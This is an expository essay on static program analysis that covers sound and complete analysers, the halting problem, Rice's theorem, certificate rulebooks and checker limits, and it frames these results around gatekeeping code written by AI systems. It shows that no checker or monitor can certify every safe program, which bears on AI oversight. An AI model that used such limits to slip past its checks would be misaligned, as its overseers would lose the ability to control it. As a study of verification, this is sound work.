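# Why program analysers are useful but cannot always be right, and what this means for verifying AI systems

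## What does it mean to judge a program without running it?

Static program analysis means working out what a computer program can do by examining its text instead of running it. An analyser is a program that takes another program as input and reports on its behaviour. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, a textbook from Aarhus University, trace the practice to the optimising compilers of the early 1960s. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the machine. An optimising compiler also tries to make those instructions run fast, which requires information such as whether a value ever changes inside a loop. Programmers have since used analysers to find errors and to prove that certain kinds of error are absent, and have built them into code editors.

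Software developers now use program analysers routinely, although a theorem from 1953 implies that none can be right about every program. A ten-line program is enough to introduce the concepts that explain how both can be true.

### One small program

A program is a text containing step-by-step instructions for a computer. An input is anything the program receives from outside, such as a typed number or a file. The program's behaviour is everything it does in response to all possible inputs, including what it prints, whether it crashes, and whether it ever stops.

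The program below is for a writer who has 100 pages to finish within 52 weeks. It reads the number of days that have passed, counts the full weeks by repeatedly subtracting seven, and prints how many pages the writer must finish in each remaining week.

```
 1  days = read_whole_number()
 2  if days < 0:
 3      days = 0
 4  weeks = 0
 5  while days >= 7:
 6      days = days - 7
 7      weeks = weeks + 1
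 8  left = 52 - weeks
 9  pace = 100 / left
10  print(pace)
```

On day 200 the program counts 28 full weeks, leaving 24, and prints a little over four pages a week. On day 364 it counts 52 weeks, leaving none, and crashes at line 9 because it tries to divide by zero. It crashes the same way on days 365 to 370. The division works for every other whole number.

A syntactic property of a program concerns its text. For example, this one has ten lines and contains one division. A semantic property concerns what the program does. This one always stops and never prints a number above 100, but it lacks the semantic property "never divides by zero". Rewriting the text without changing the behaviour can change a program's syntactic properties but not its semantic ones. Replacing lines 4 to 7 with a single whole-number division by seven would shorten this program from ten lines to seven, and it would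 still crash on day 364. Lecture slides from Brown University's *Introduction* make the same distinction for abstract machines: the number of internal states is not a behavioural property, since two machines can behave identically and have different numbers of states.

Whether a behaviour counts as a fault depends on the specification, which states precisely what the program must or must not do. On day 400 the program prints −20 pages a week, which is no use to the writer. That run satisfies the specification "never divide by zero" but violates "always print a positive number". Some specifications suit nearly every program, and Møller and Schwartzbach list examples such as never dividing by zero and never reading a variable before giving it a value. They judge that the most successful error-detecting tools check general properties like these. Other specifications have to come from the programmer,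 because only the programmer knows what the program is for.

### What tests leave open

Suppose the programmer tries the program on days 0, 10, 100, 200 and 350. All five runs print sensible numbers, the last one a demanding 50 pages a week. But the claim is about every whole number anybody could type, and the seven numbers that break it are just above 350. Møller and Schwartzbach give an example that is even harder to catch by testing, a short C program full of memory errors, none of which shows up unless somebody starts the program with exactly 42 arguments.

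More tests help less than one might hope. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) argued that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in a new computer at his university that multiplied two numbers of 27 binary digits each. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users still need all of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up.

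That is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that if a program has a small finite set of inputs, a tester can try every one, which amounts to a proof. Most programs have too many inputs for this, and larger programs are also less likely to be correct. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p<sup>N</sup>. For a thousand components, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, that is about 37 per cent.

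Dijkstra's solution was to examine the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a closed box. A program's structure is its text, which is fixed and finite, but that text can set off many computations that unfold over time. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he asked programmers to make the gap between the text and the computations as narrow as possible.

Understanding a program by reading its text can also take too many steps if the reader follows every route separately. A program with N if-statements in a row, each choosing between two branches, has 2<sup>N</sup> routes through it. In *Structured programming*, a 1969 working paper, Dijkstra counted the steps of reasoning needed to understand such a program. Following every route separately takes N × 2<sup>N</sup> steps. Working out once what each if-statement achieves, whichever branch the computer takes, and then reasoning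 with those summaries takes 3N. For twenty if-statements, the first method takes about 21 million steps and the second takes 60.

An analyser also works with summaries. It goes through the program's text and keeps a description that covers all possible runs together (the section on how analysers and type checkers reach their verdicts explains how). In the writer's program, `days` is zero or more after line 3. The loop adds one to `weeks` an unknown number of times, so `weeks` is zero or more, and `left` is therefore 52 or less. Zero lies in that range, so the analyser warns about line 9 without trying day 364. *Static Program Analysis* (Shtossel, 2004), a set of lecture notes, describes such a tool as a special-purpose theorem prover that derives facts that hold on every execution.

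An analyser doesn't need to know what a user will type, because it can allow for every possible input. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (Cuoq, 2013) gives the example of a program that reads one character and uses its numerical code to pick a slot in a list of five. Frama-C, the analyser Cuoq worked on, assumes that the code could be anything from −1 to 255, so it warns that the code may fall outside the list.

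Judging a program from its text is still hard. Møller and Schwartzbach show a two-line program that reads three whole numbers and prints whether their cubes add up to 42. It can print "true" only if such numbers exist, and mathematicians had been asking whether they do since 1954. In 2019, after more than a million hours of computing, they found that such numbers exist.

### Three verdicts, two errors

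An analyser can give three verdicts on a program: safe, unsafe, or don't know. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, the rulebook of a competition among verification tools, calls these TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN. A tool that crashes, or runs out of time or memory, gets UNKNOWN. A tool that answers TRUE or FALSE must also produce a witness, which is evidence for its verdict.

Set against what is really the case, the verdicts give this table:

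| Verdict | The program has no fault | The program has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | correct | missed fault |
| Unsafe | false alarm | correct |
| Don't know | no error, no help | no error, no help |

A missed fault is a real fault in a program that the analyser passed. Treating the five tests above as a verdict of "safe" would have produced a missed fault.

A false alarm is a warning about a fault that cannot occur. For example, the writer could repair the program by adding a rule after line 3 that lowers any number above 363 to 363. Then `weeks` can never exceed 51, `left` is at least 1, and the division always works. An analyser that records only the lowest and highest possible value of each variable will still warn about the division. It does not record that `weeks` rises by one each time `days` falls by seven, so it cannot rule out that the loop runs 52 times.

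How bad each error is depends on the user, but the competition assigns each a fixed score. Beyer (2024), in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, gives the scores for that year's contest: 2 points for a confirmed proof that a program is safe, 1 for a confirmed fault, 0 for "unknown", minus 16 for a false alarm and minus 32 for passing a faulty program. One missed fault therefore cancels sixteen correct proofs. A tool that guesses "safe" gains points on average only if it is right more than 94% of the time, so answering "unknown" is usually the better policy. The contest has kept growing, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports that its fifteenth edition added tasks in a new format, SV-LIB.

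In everyday use, analysers tend not to report the third verdict, "don't know", separately. A programmer wants to know where to look, so the tool prints "possible division by zero" both when it has found a fault and when it has failed to rule one out. Every result is then either a pass or a warning, and a "don't know" about a faultless program becomes a false alarm.

### Sound and complete

An analyser is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never passes a program that lacks the property, so the missed-fault cell of the table stays empty. An analyser is complete if it passes every program that has the property. With the outcomes reduced to two, this means that it never raises a false alarm.

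An analyser can be trivially sound by warning about every program, or trivially complete by passing every program. Cuoq's example for memory errors is a tool that flags every place where a program accesses memory through an address. It would miss no errors, but nobody would use it. The interesting tools are sound and nearly complete, complete and nearly sound, or close to both.

Two common measures show how close an analyser comes to warning about every real fault and nothing else. Precision is the share of warnings that point to real faults. Recall is the share of real faults that get a warning. Suppose a program contains 200 divisions, ten of which can fail, and an analyser warns about 25, including nine of the ten. Its precision is 9/25, or 36 per cent, and its recall is 90 per cent. It is not complete, because it warns about 16 harmless divisions that the programmer must then check, and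 it is not sound, because it misses one fault.

Some sources in this field swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". The coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) calls a tool complete if it finds all violations of a rule and sound if it gives no false alarms. A 2025 security course at POSTECH, a Korean university, also teaches that every bug reported by a sound algorithm is real. The disagreement goes back to at least 2005, when PLDI's *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* opened with a discussion of soundness between two camps. According to Reid's (2020) summary, *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, by Patrice Godefroid of Bell Laboratories, argued that researchers should look for "sound bugs", meaning bugs that can actually occur. The other paper in that session, *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* by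 Xie, Naik and colleagues, used "soundness" to mean the ability to detect all errors of a certain class.

Both camps are using the terms correctly. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, derives both usages from one rule of mathematical logic: a method is sound if everything it claims is true, and complete if it claims everything that is true. The usages differ because the two kinds of tool make different claims. A verifier claims that a program has no faults, so a sound verifier misses none. A bug finder claims that a particular fault is real, so a sound bug finder raises no false alarms. A bug finder that misses no faults is complete, which is why Smaragdakis writes that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder".

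The same wrong answer can make one tool incomplete and another unsound, as Bertrand Meyer shows with an example in Communications of the ACM. Suppose a tool declares a piece of code dead, meaning that it can never run, when it can. If the tool is a style checker that complains about dead code, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If it is a compiler that deletes dead code, it has broken the program and is unsound. From here on, "sound" means that no fault gets through and "complete" means that no false alarm occurs, even where a cited author uses the terms the other way round.

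### From compiler warnings to proofs

Analysers differ enormously in what they cost and what they promise. Four familiar kinds, starting from the cheap and fallible end:

- Compiler warnings come almost free with a translation the programmer needs anyway, and GCC's *Options to Request or Suppress Warnings*, the manual page of a widely used compiler, describes them as reports of constructions that are "not inherently erroneous" but risky.
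- A type checker makes sure that a program does not apply an operation to the wrong kind of value, such as a division to a piece of text.
- A bug finder searches the program for places where something probably goes wrong, at a higher price in computing and in the programmer's attention, and usually without promising to find everything.
- A proof-based verifier establishes by mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every input, often with help from people who write the specification and supply hints for the difficult steps.

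The type checker doesn't quite fit the scale. It takes little computation, yet if the language has a sound type system it also gives a guarantee, which most bug finders do not. It can do both partly because it checks very little. An ordinary type checker would pass the writer's program, because line 9 divides one number by another and the checker doesn't distinguish zero from other numbers. Programmers in many languages also help it by writing down what kind of value each variable holds. Xie and colleagues observe that a small amount of extra information like this can turn an undecidable problem, one that no algorithm answers correctly for every input, into one that can be solved in time proportional to the program's length.

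Even type checkers were slow to offer this guarantee. The designers of C and C++, the dominant languages of the 1980s, deliberately left their type systems unsound because they thought a sound one would be too slow and awkward to use. The first widely used language with a static type system meant to be sound was Java, in the mid-1990s. Xie and colleagues consider this delay normal, because every tool has to balance the faults it misses against the computing it needs and the time it takes from its users. They expected sound tools to be adopted first where a single missed fault could be catastrophic.

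False alarms can make people abandon an analyser even if it never misses a fault. Meyer agrees that a false alarm does less harm than a missed fault, but he reports what he calls the golden rule of the field, that false alarms kill an analyser. People are thrilled by the first run, then give up when irrelevant warnings bury the useful ones. The number of false alarms varies greatly from program to program, as Cuoq found with Frama-C, a sound analyser. On QuickLZ, a compression library, it gave a few false alarms and found one real bug, since fixed. On an implementation of Skein, a cryptographic function, it found no bugs and gave no false alarms. On Zlib, another compression library, it gave plenty of false alarms and, when he wrote, had found only one extremely minor issue.

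So a sound analyser can avoid both kinds of error on a particular program. Why can no analyser do this on every program, and why are analysers that lack one of the two properties still worth using?

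## Why can no analyser be right about every program?

One of the simplest questions about a program is whether it ever stops. The writer's program always does, because each pass through its loop subtracts seven from `days`. Other loops can run forever, and programmers would welcome a tool that always warned them in advance. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program, whether it stops, and no algorithm can solve it.

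Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers, an attribution that *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) examines. Strachey (1965) published one of the shortest proofs, only a few lines long, in a letter to The Computer Journal. He recalled that Turing had explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, but that he had promptly forgotten the details and was left with an uneasy feeling that the proof must be long.

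### A program that does the opposite

Suppose we had a function called `stops`. Given any program that needs no input, it always returns the correct answer, which is True if the program eventually stops and False if it runs forever. We could then write the following program, a Python version of Strachey's. Lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) use nearly the same one.

```
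def contrary():
    while stops(contrary):
        pass
```

`pass` means "do nothing". The program calls `stops` on itself and keeps looping as long as the answer is True.

If `stops(contrary)` returns True, the loop never ends, so `contrary` runs forever and True was wrong. If it returns False, the loop ends at once, so `contrary` stops and False was wrong. The function has to return one of the two, and both are wrong, so no such function exists.

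The proof would work even if Python didn't let a function mention its own name, because a program can receive its own text as input. Suppose `stops(text, data)` predicts whether the program with that text stops on that data. We can then write a program that takes a text, runs forever if `stops(text, text)` is True, and stops otherwise. When this program runs on its own text, either answer from `stops` is again wrong.

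`contrary` creates no paradox when `stops` is a real, imperfect predictor. For example, one predictor could run a program for a million steps and return False if it has not stopped by then. `contrary` calls this predictor, gets False after the million steps and then stops, so the prediction is wrong. Another predictor could run the program with no limit and return True once it stops. Given `contrary`, this predictor never returns an answer, right or wrong, because running `contrary` begins with a call to the predictor, which starts another run of `contrary`, and so on.

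### From stopping to every other behaviour

Rice's theorem extends undecidability from stopping to every nontrivial semantic property of programs in a Turing-complete language, which is a language able to express every computation, given unlimited time and memory. A semantic property concerns a program's behaviour, and it is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice (1953) stated the theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for sets of numbers that a program can list. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can tell from the program whether its set has the property.

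The proof turns a perfect analyser for any such property into a perfect halting predictor. Take "never divides by zero", the property that the writer's program lacked, and suppose that a function `safe` always gives the right verdict on it. To find out whether some program M stops, write this:

```
def combined():
    simulate(M)
    print(1 / 0)
```

Here `simulate` runs M step by step inside a sealed-off interpreter. If M divides by zero, the error stays inside the interpreter and counts as M stopping. The last line runs only if M stops, so `combined` divides by zero exactly when M stops. A correct `safe(combined)` would therefore return False if M stops and True if M runs forever, without anyone having to run `combined`. That would make `safe` a perfect halting predictor, and since none exists, `safe` cannot exist either.

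This kind of argument, called a reduction, shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another. It works with any forbidden act in the last line. DTU's slides use a function named `fire_the_nukes`, and researchers have made the same argument about AI systems that harm people (see the section on neural networks and AI agents). Slides from the University of Maryland apply it to programs that read beyond the end of a list. They also mention other undecidable questions that matter for security, such as whether a program uses a piece of memory after giving it up.

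The general proof must also cover semantic properties that don't have the form "never do X". It uses the silent program, which runs forever without doing anything visible. Because the property is nontrivial, some program Q differs from the silent program in whether it has the property. We can then build a new program that simulates M without any visible effect and then behaves like Q. This program behaves exactly like Q if M stops, and exactly like the silent program if M never stops. Correctly deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore also settle whether M stops.

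This proof works only for properties that depend purely on behaviour, so it doesn't cover syntactic ones such as "has ten lines". It also doesn't cover some properties of how a program runs. *Rice's theorem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example "stops within five steps", which anybody can check by running the program for five steps. Two programs can compute the same results even if only one of them stops within five steps, so this property concerns how a program reaches its results rather than what they are.

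Even an analyser that gives only vague answers can't always give the most precise answer its vocabulary allows. The analyser in the previous section, for example, recorded only the lowest and highest possible value of each variable. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of Rice's theorem for such tools in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They fix a vocabulary of statements about programs, such as "the result lies between 1 and 5", and require the analyser to return a true statement for every program. If the statements are about behaviour, the analyser can always return the strongest true one only if each statement in the vocabulary holds for every program or for none. So an analyser that reports ranges can't always find the tightest range.

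### Four demands that no analyser can meet together

The function `stops` had to accept any program, work without help, always answer, and never be wrong. Dropping any one of these requirements removes the contradiction, but each choice has a drawback.

An analyser that doesn't have to accept every program can require programs to be written in a restricted language. Slides from Brown University show a language that rejects functions that call themselves. With no other way to repeat forever, every program in such a language stops, and the halting problem disappears. The slides add that Rice's theorem is true only for Turing-complete languages. This holds for a property such as "returns 0 on input 7", which becomes decidable if every program stops, because anybody can run the program on 7 and wait.

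Questions about infinitely many inputs can be undecidable even for programs that always stop. For any program M, we can write another that, on input n, simulates M for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The new program always stops, but it returns 0 on every input exactly when M never stops. So no algorithm can decide whether a program always returns 0, even if the program is certain to finish. Rice had already observed that his result still holds when restricted to primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computable using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Ruling out endless loops is therefore far from enough to make all questions about the behaviour of a language's programs decidable.

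A programmer can help an analyser by supplying a proof that the program meets its specification, so that the tool only has to check the proof. Checking always finishes, because the proof is finite and the tool goes through it line by line. But finding the proof may be very hard, and for any fixed method of checking, some safe programs have no proof that would pass.

An analyser that need not always answer can run until it reaches a definite result, like the predictor that runs a program with no time limit, or it can stop and return "don't know". An analyser that may err can be sound but raise false alarms, or complete but miss faults. According to the Maryland slides, an analysis that never finishes confuses its users, so tools tend to have false alarms, missed errors or both.

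### What an observer can confirm

Allowing an analyser to give no answer for some programs helps with some questions more than others. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program that has it and never does so for a program that lacks it. The procedure may run forever on a program that lacks the property. A property is decidable if some procedure always outputs the right answer, "yes" or "no", for every program.

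"This program stops" is confirmable, because a procedure can run the program and output yes when it stops. If "this program never stops" were also confirmable, we could alternate between the two confirming procedures, one step at a time, until one of them output yes. That would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so "this program never stops" is not confirmable.

Confirming a property is closely related to proving it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint from Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, defines a certificate as finite evidence that a procedure can check in finite time. If every program with a property has a certificate, a procedure can confirm the property by trying all possible certificates. Conversely, if a procedure confirms the property, the number of steps it took can serve as the certificate, since anyone can rerun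 it for that many steps. So a property can be confirmed exactly when a single checking method accepts a certificate for every program that has the property and rejects all certificates for programs that lack it.

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for certifying that a program complies with a norm and one for certifying that it violates the norm. The preprint considers three norms separately:

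| Norm | Can a rulebook certify every violation? | Can a rulebook certify every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every input | No | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |

To check the prohibition, the gatekeeper can run the program and wait. If the program performs the forbidden act at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate that anybody can check by running the program that far. But a thousand steps without the act don't show that the next step will be safe. No other kind of evidence can cover every safe program either, because `combined` is safe exactly when M never stops. If every safe program had a certificate, we could use those certificates to confirm that M never stops whenever that is true, and no method can do that for every M.

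The other "no" entries have proofs of the same kind. Each uses a program that falls into the relevant category exactly when M never stops.

Suppose the norm is that every input must eventually get an answer. Compliance is not confirmable, because we can write a program that, on input n, simulates M for n steps, then runs forever if M has stopped and answers 0 otherwise. This program answers every input exactly when M never stops. Violations are not confirmable either, because we can write a second program that ignores its input, simulates M, and answers 0 once M stops. It leaves its inputs unanswered exactly when M never stops. In practice, an observer can't be sure from a quick answer to one input that the next will get an answer, and an unanswered input may just be taking a long time.

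For secrecy, the secret is a single digit, 0 or 1, and a program complies if it publishes the same sequence of values in both cases. A program that simulates M and then publishes the secret complies exactly when M never stops, so compliance is not confirmable. A second program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but simulates M before publishing 0 if the secret is 1. If M stops, this program publishes a single 0 in both cases and complies. If M never stops, it publishes nothing when the secret is 1, which leaks the secret. Violations are therefore not confirmable either.

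The secrecy result depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer sees the published values in order but has no clock, and cannot tell a run that has stopped from one that is still going. If the norm also required the two reports to appear at the same times, any difference would appear at a definite step, and violations could be confirmed. The result therefore applies to one definition of secrecy, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges.

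The prohibition is the easiest of the three norms in another sense. A device that correctly answered every halting question could decide whether a program obeys the prohibition, by determining whether a search for the forbidden act in the program's run ever ends. It still could not decide in general whether a program obeys the other two norms, because each involves an endless series of halting questions, one for every input or every position in the report.

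### Properties that a finite record can settle

A single rule explains which entries in the table are "yes", and Rice had already guessed a version of it. He described a way to list all programs with a given property. The method takes a list of finite sets of numbers, which he called key sets, and runs all programs side by side. As soon as a program's output includes every number in one of the key sets, the method lists that program. Rice conjectured that every confirmable property of the sets that programs produce arises in this way. The theorem that settled his conjecture is now called the Rice–Shapiro theorem, after him and the logician Norman Shapiro.

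Pérez-Acle proves a counterpart for visible actions. A property of visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a program can generate a list of finite records such that the programs with the property are exactly those whose behaviour includes at least one record on the list. A record might be "on input 0, it published 3 and then performed the forbidden act".

A confirmable property must therefore meet two conditions. A program that has the property must still have it if we add new behaviour and keep all the old behaviour, because the old record still fits. Some finite part of the program's behaviour must also be enough to establish the property, because each record is finite.

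"Performs the forbidden act" passes both tests. "Never performs it" fails the first, because the silent program has the property but loses it if it also performs the act. "Answers every input" fails the second, because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs. "Leaks the secret" fails the first. A program that publishes 1 for one value of the secret and nothing for the other leaks the secret, but it stops leaking if it also publishes 1 for the other value.

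Rice's theorem also follows. The silent program does nothing, so every program does at least as much as it does. If the side of a property that contains the silent program were confirmable, then by the first test, every program would be on that side, and the property would be trivial. So for any nontrivial property of visible behaviour, that side is not confirmable, which makes the property undecidable.

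Pérez-Acle therefore recommends that, where possible, a requirement name something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts in a given run. A finite record can show that this happened, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

### The Goldbach program

The programs in these proofs may seem contrived, since nobody needs to run `combined`. But very ordinary code can raise the same difficulty:

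```
n = 4
while sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
print(1 / 0)
```

The function `sum_of_two_primes` tries every pair of primes smaller than n, so it always finishes. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and divides by zero only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it since the eighteenth century, and computers have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Proving that this four-line program never divides by zero would prove the conjecture.

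Testing helps very little here. Pérez-Acle tested a version of this program for up to a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every test. A similar program for the false conjecture "every square is below one million" failed at step 1,001, so the tests could catch a violation that came early enough.

The program in the previous section that looked for three cubes adding up to 42 was also hard to judge, but a search eventually settled the question. The Goldbach program is safe only if its search never succeeds. No amount of searching can show that, so knowing that the program is safe requires a mathematical proof.

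A rulebook could certify the Goldbach program without anybody proving the conjecture, contrary to what Pérez-Acle writes. It could contain the rule "this program is safe", with no argument behind it. If the conjecture is true, the rule is correct and the rulebook may well be sound, but nobody would have good reason to trust it.

### Every sound rulebook leaves out a safe program

Since no rulebook can certify every safe program, each sound one must leave some out. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one of them. Let `check(program, c)` be the rulebook's checking procedure, which returns True if c is a valid certificate that the program never divides by zero. Then write:

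```
def defiant():
    for c in all_possible_certificates():
        if check(defiant, c):
            print(1 / 0)
```

The program `defiant` searches for a certificate of its own safety and divides by zero if it finds one. Suppose the rulebook has such a certificate. Then `defiant` eventually finds it and divides by zero, so the rulebook has certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, so no such certificate exists. The search therefore goes on forever and `defiant` never divides by zero, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook doesn't certify.

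`defiant`, the program that `check` fails to certify, consists of the text of `check` and a few fixed lines around it, so it is only a constant number of bits longer than `check`. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple sound checkers, one of which certified any program that didn't contain the forbidden instruction. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the added lines took 938 to 949 characters. No checker certified the program built from it, and none of those programs performed the forbidden act in 100,000 steps.

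The rulebook cannot certify `defiant`, but we know that `defiant` is safe because we assumed that the rulebook is sound. Anybody who accepts that assumption can add a rule saying that `defiant` is safe. The longer rulebook is still sound, but the same construction yields a new safe program that it omits. If a sound rulebook omitted only finitely many safe programs, adding a rule for each one would make it complete, which is impossible. So every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs.

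The preprint extends the construction to both sides of the other two norms. Its proof for programs that answer every input needs a small repair. The printed program searches all certificates before it answers, so if there is no certificate, it never answers. The fix is to try only the first n certificates on input n. If the rulebook had a certificate, the program would find it on every large enough input and run forever. A sound rulebook therefore has none, and the program answers every input.

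None of this establishes what share of safe programs a rulebook omits. The construction produces programs tailored to a particular checker, but the programs people ordinarily write may be much easier to judge, as the next section discusses.

### Single programs and coin flips

These theorems are about analysers that must handle every program, and they don't imply that any particular program is inherently unpredictable. Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For any single program, one of two trivial analysers gives the right verdict: the one that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe". This is true even of the Goldbach program, although nobody yet knows which of the two is right.

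The same goes for any finite collection of programs. For any length limit, such as a thousand characters, there is a table with the right verdict on every program up to that length. But no algorithm can produce the right table for every length, because one could then judge any program by measuring its length, producing the table and looking up the verdict. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. Even `contrary` is easy for anybody to judge except the predictor it was written to defeat. For example, the version written to defeat the predictor that gives up after a million steps plainly stops.

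Letting the analyser flip coins doesn't help, even though `contrary` works by doing the opposite of what the predictor answers and can't compute in advance how a coin will land. Pérez-Acle shows this with an argument that turns a good enough guesser into an ordinary algorithm.

If a coin-flipping analyser gave the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every program, an analyser that flips no coins could use it to be right about every program. This second analyser would go through all possible sequences of one coin flip, then of two, then of three, and so on. For each sequence, it would run the coin-flipping analyser for as many steps as the sequence has flips, using those flips as the coins. At each length, it would record the share of sequences that gave the answer "safe" and the share that gave "unsafe", and it would return the first verdict whose share passed one half. That verdict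 would be right, because the share for the wrong verdict never exceeds 1/3, while the share for the right verdict climbs towards a limit of at least 2/3 and so eventually passes one half.

This procedure flips no coins, always answers and is never wrong, so it would decide an undecidable property. The coin-flipping analyser therefore cannot exist. The procedure would be too slow to use, since the number of sequences doubles with every flip, but the proof only requires it to finish eventually. The proof also assumes the analyser is right with probability 2/3 on every program, including programs written to defeat it. It doesn't rule out a coin-flipping analyser that is right about most of the programs people actually write.

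## Does the limit matter for finite machines and ordinary programs?

The theorems in the previous section apply to programs with unlimited time and memory, and they cover every possible program, including ones nobody would write. One practical objection is that real computers are finite, so undecidability may never arise on them. Another is that even if it does, hard programs may be so rare that an analyser could be right nearly all the time.

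### Finite memory

When a program runs on a machine with m bits of memory, those bits hold everything that can change during the run, including which instruction comes next. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the machine has at most 2<sup>m</sup> states. If the program reads no further input once it has started, each state determines the next. A run of more than 2<sup>m</sup> steps must therefore visit some state twice, after which the program repeats the same cycle forever. We can find out whether it ever divides by zero by running it for 2<sup>m</sup> steps. If it hasn't done so by then, it never will. Every other question about its behaviour is also decidable, because by then the program has reached every state it ever will. If the program does read input as it runs, we can follow each possible input from each state, and there are still only finitely many states to check.

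For very small machines, this method is practical. Pérez-Acle sorted all 2,744 possible machines with three states and found that 1,850 never perform the forbidden act and 894 do. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. At a billion steps a second, it would take about 585 years to work through all the states of 64 bits, which is enough memory to hold one large whole number. A kilobyte has roughly 10<sup>2466</sup> states.

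Finite memory can also change the question. The Goldbach program divides by zero only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Suppose we translate it into a language that stores whole numbers in 64 bits and goes back to 0 after the largest one. If the program finds no such even number before then, n returns to 0, which is not the sum of two primes, and the program divides by zero. This version is therefore faulty whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true, although at a billion numbers a second the fault could take almost 300 years to appear.

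### Programs with a deadline

A limit on the number of steps also removes undecidability, however much memory the program has. We can decide whether a program divides by zero within its first T steps by running it for T steps and watching. Users would like a checker that reads the program and gives the same answer sooner.

Suppose `check(program, T)` always gives the right answer, "safe" if the program doesn't divide by zero in its first T steps and "unsafe" if it does. Then choose a number T and write:

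```
def rebel():
    if check(rebel, T) == "safe":
        print(1 / 0)
```

If `check` returns "safe" with a few steps to spare, `rebel` proves it wrong by dividing by zero before the deadline. If `check` returns "unsafe", it is also wrong, because `rebel` then stops without dividing by zero. `check` can be right about `rebel` only by taking so long that the T steps run out before `rebel` gets the answer. Then "safe" is correct, because the division by zero comes too late to count.

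Pérez-Acle proves that any always-correct checker needs at least T/c steps on such a program when T is large. The constant c depends on the overhead of running one program inside another. `rebel` stays short because only the number T in its text grows, and a deadline of a trillion steps takes 13 digits to write.

Pérez-Acle also built programs like `rebel` to defeat eight actual checkers, using eight deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program up to the deadline took T + 1 steps and was correct every time. The seven faster checkers were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the run, one that searched the text for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin. The coin-flipper presumably failed every time because the experiments used repeatable pseudo-random numbers, which the program written against it could reproduce. With a real coin, it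 would have been right about half the time.

Instead of using a checker, one can run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden act if the program attempts it. This also takes about T steps, so in the worst case an always-correct checker cannot be much faster than a sandbox. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes err or answer "don't know". However, this comparison covers only a single run. A sandbox has to guard every later run too, whereas one verdict from an analyser can cover all inputs. The theorem also doesn't limit how fast a checker can be on average.

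Setting T to 2<sup>m</sup> doesn't quite prove that judging programs with m bits of memory takes about 2<sup>m</sup> steps, though Pérez-Acle draws roughly that conclusion. `rebel` has to run the checker in its own memory, so if the checker needs more than m bits, `rebel` does too and isn't one of the programs in question. Whether a much faster method works for all programs confined to m bits is an open problem in complexity theory.

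The argument does limit the checker's memory. If an always-correct checker needed much less than m bits, a version of `rebel` without a deadline could run it within m bits and make its answer wrong. So a checker that is right about every program that fits on a laptop needs roughly as much memory as the laptop.

### Two million random programs

`rebel` was designed only to make a checker fail. To find out how often programs without that purpose make a checker fail, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs had three variables and could do simple things such as load a number from 0 to 7, add or subtract one, jump to another instruction, publish a value, or perform the forbidden act. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the forbidden act had not occurred.

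Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden act within a few steps. The median was between step 2 and step 6 at every program length. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. Among the longest unsafe programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Across the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

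These figures probably overstate the test's accuracy. Pérez-Acle counted a program only if its true status was known, for example because it halted or entered a provable cycle, and the excluded programs are the most likely to be hard. Each program also ran on only one input, so the test never faced a program that fails on some inputs but not others, like the writer's program, which works on day 200 and crashes on day 364. And since the random programs could load no number above 7, few of them had a large number to count down from. A short program that counts down from d before performing the forbidden act does so at step 2d + 3, so a two-million-step test would miss the act if the program loaded a million instead of 7.

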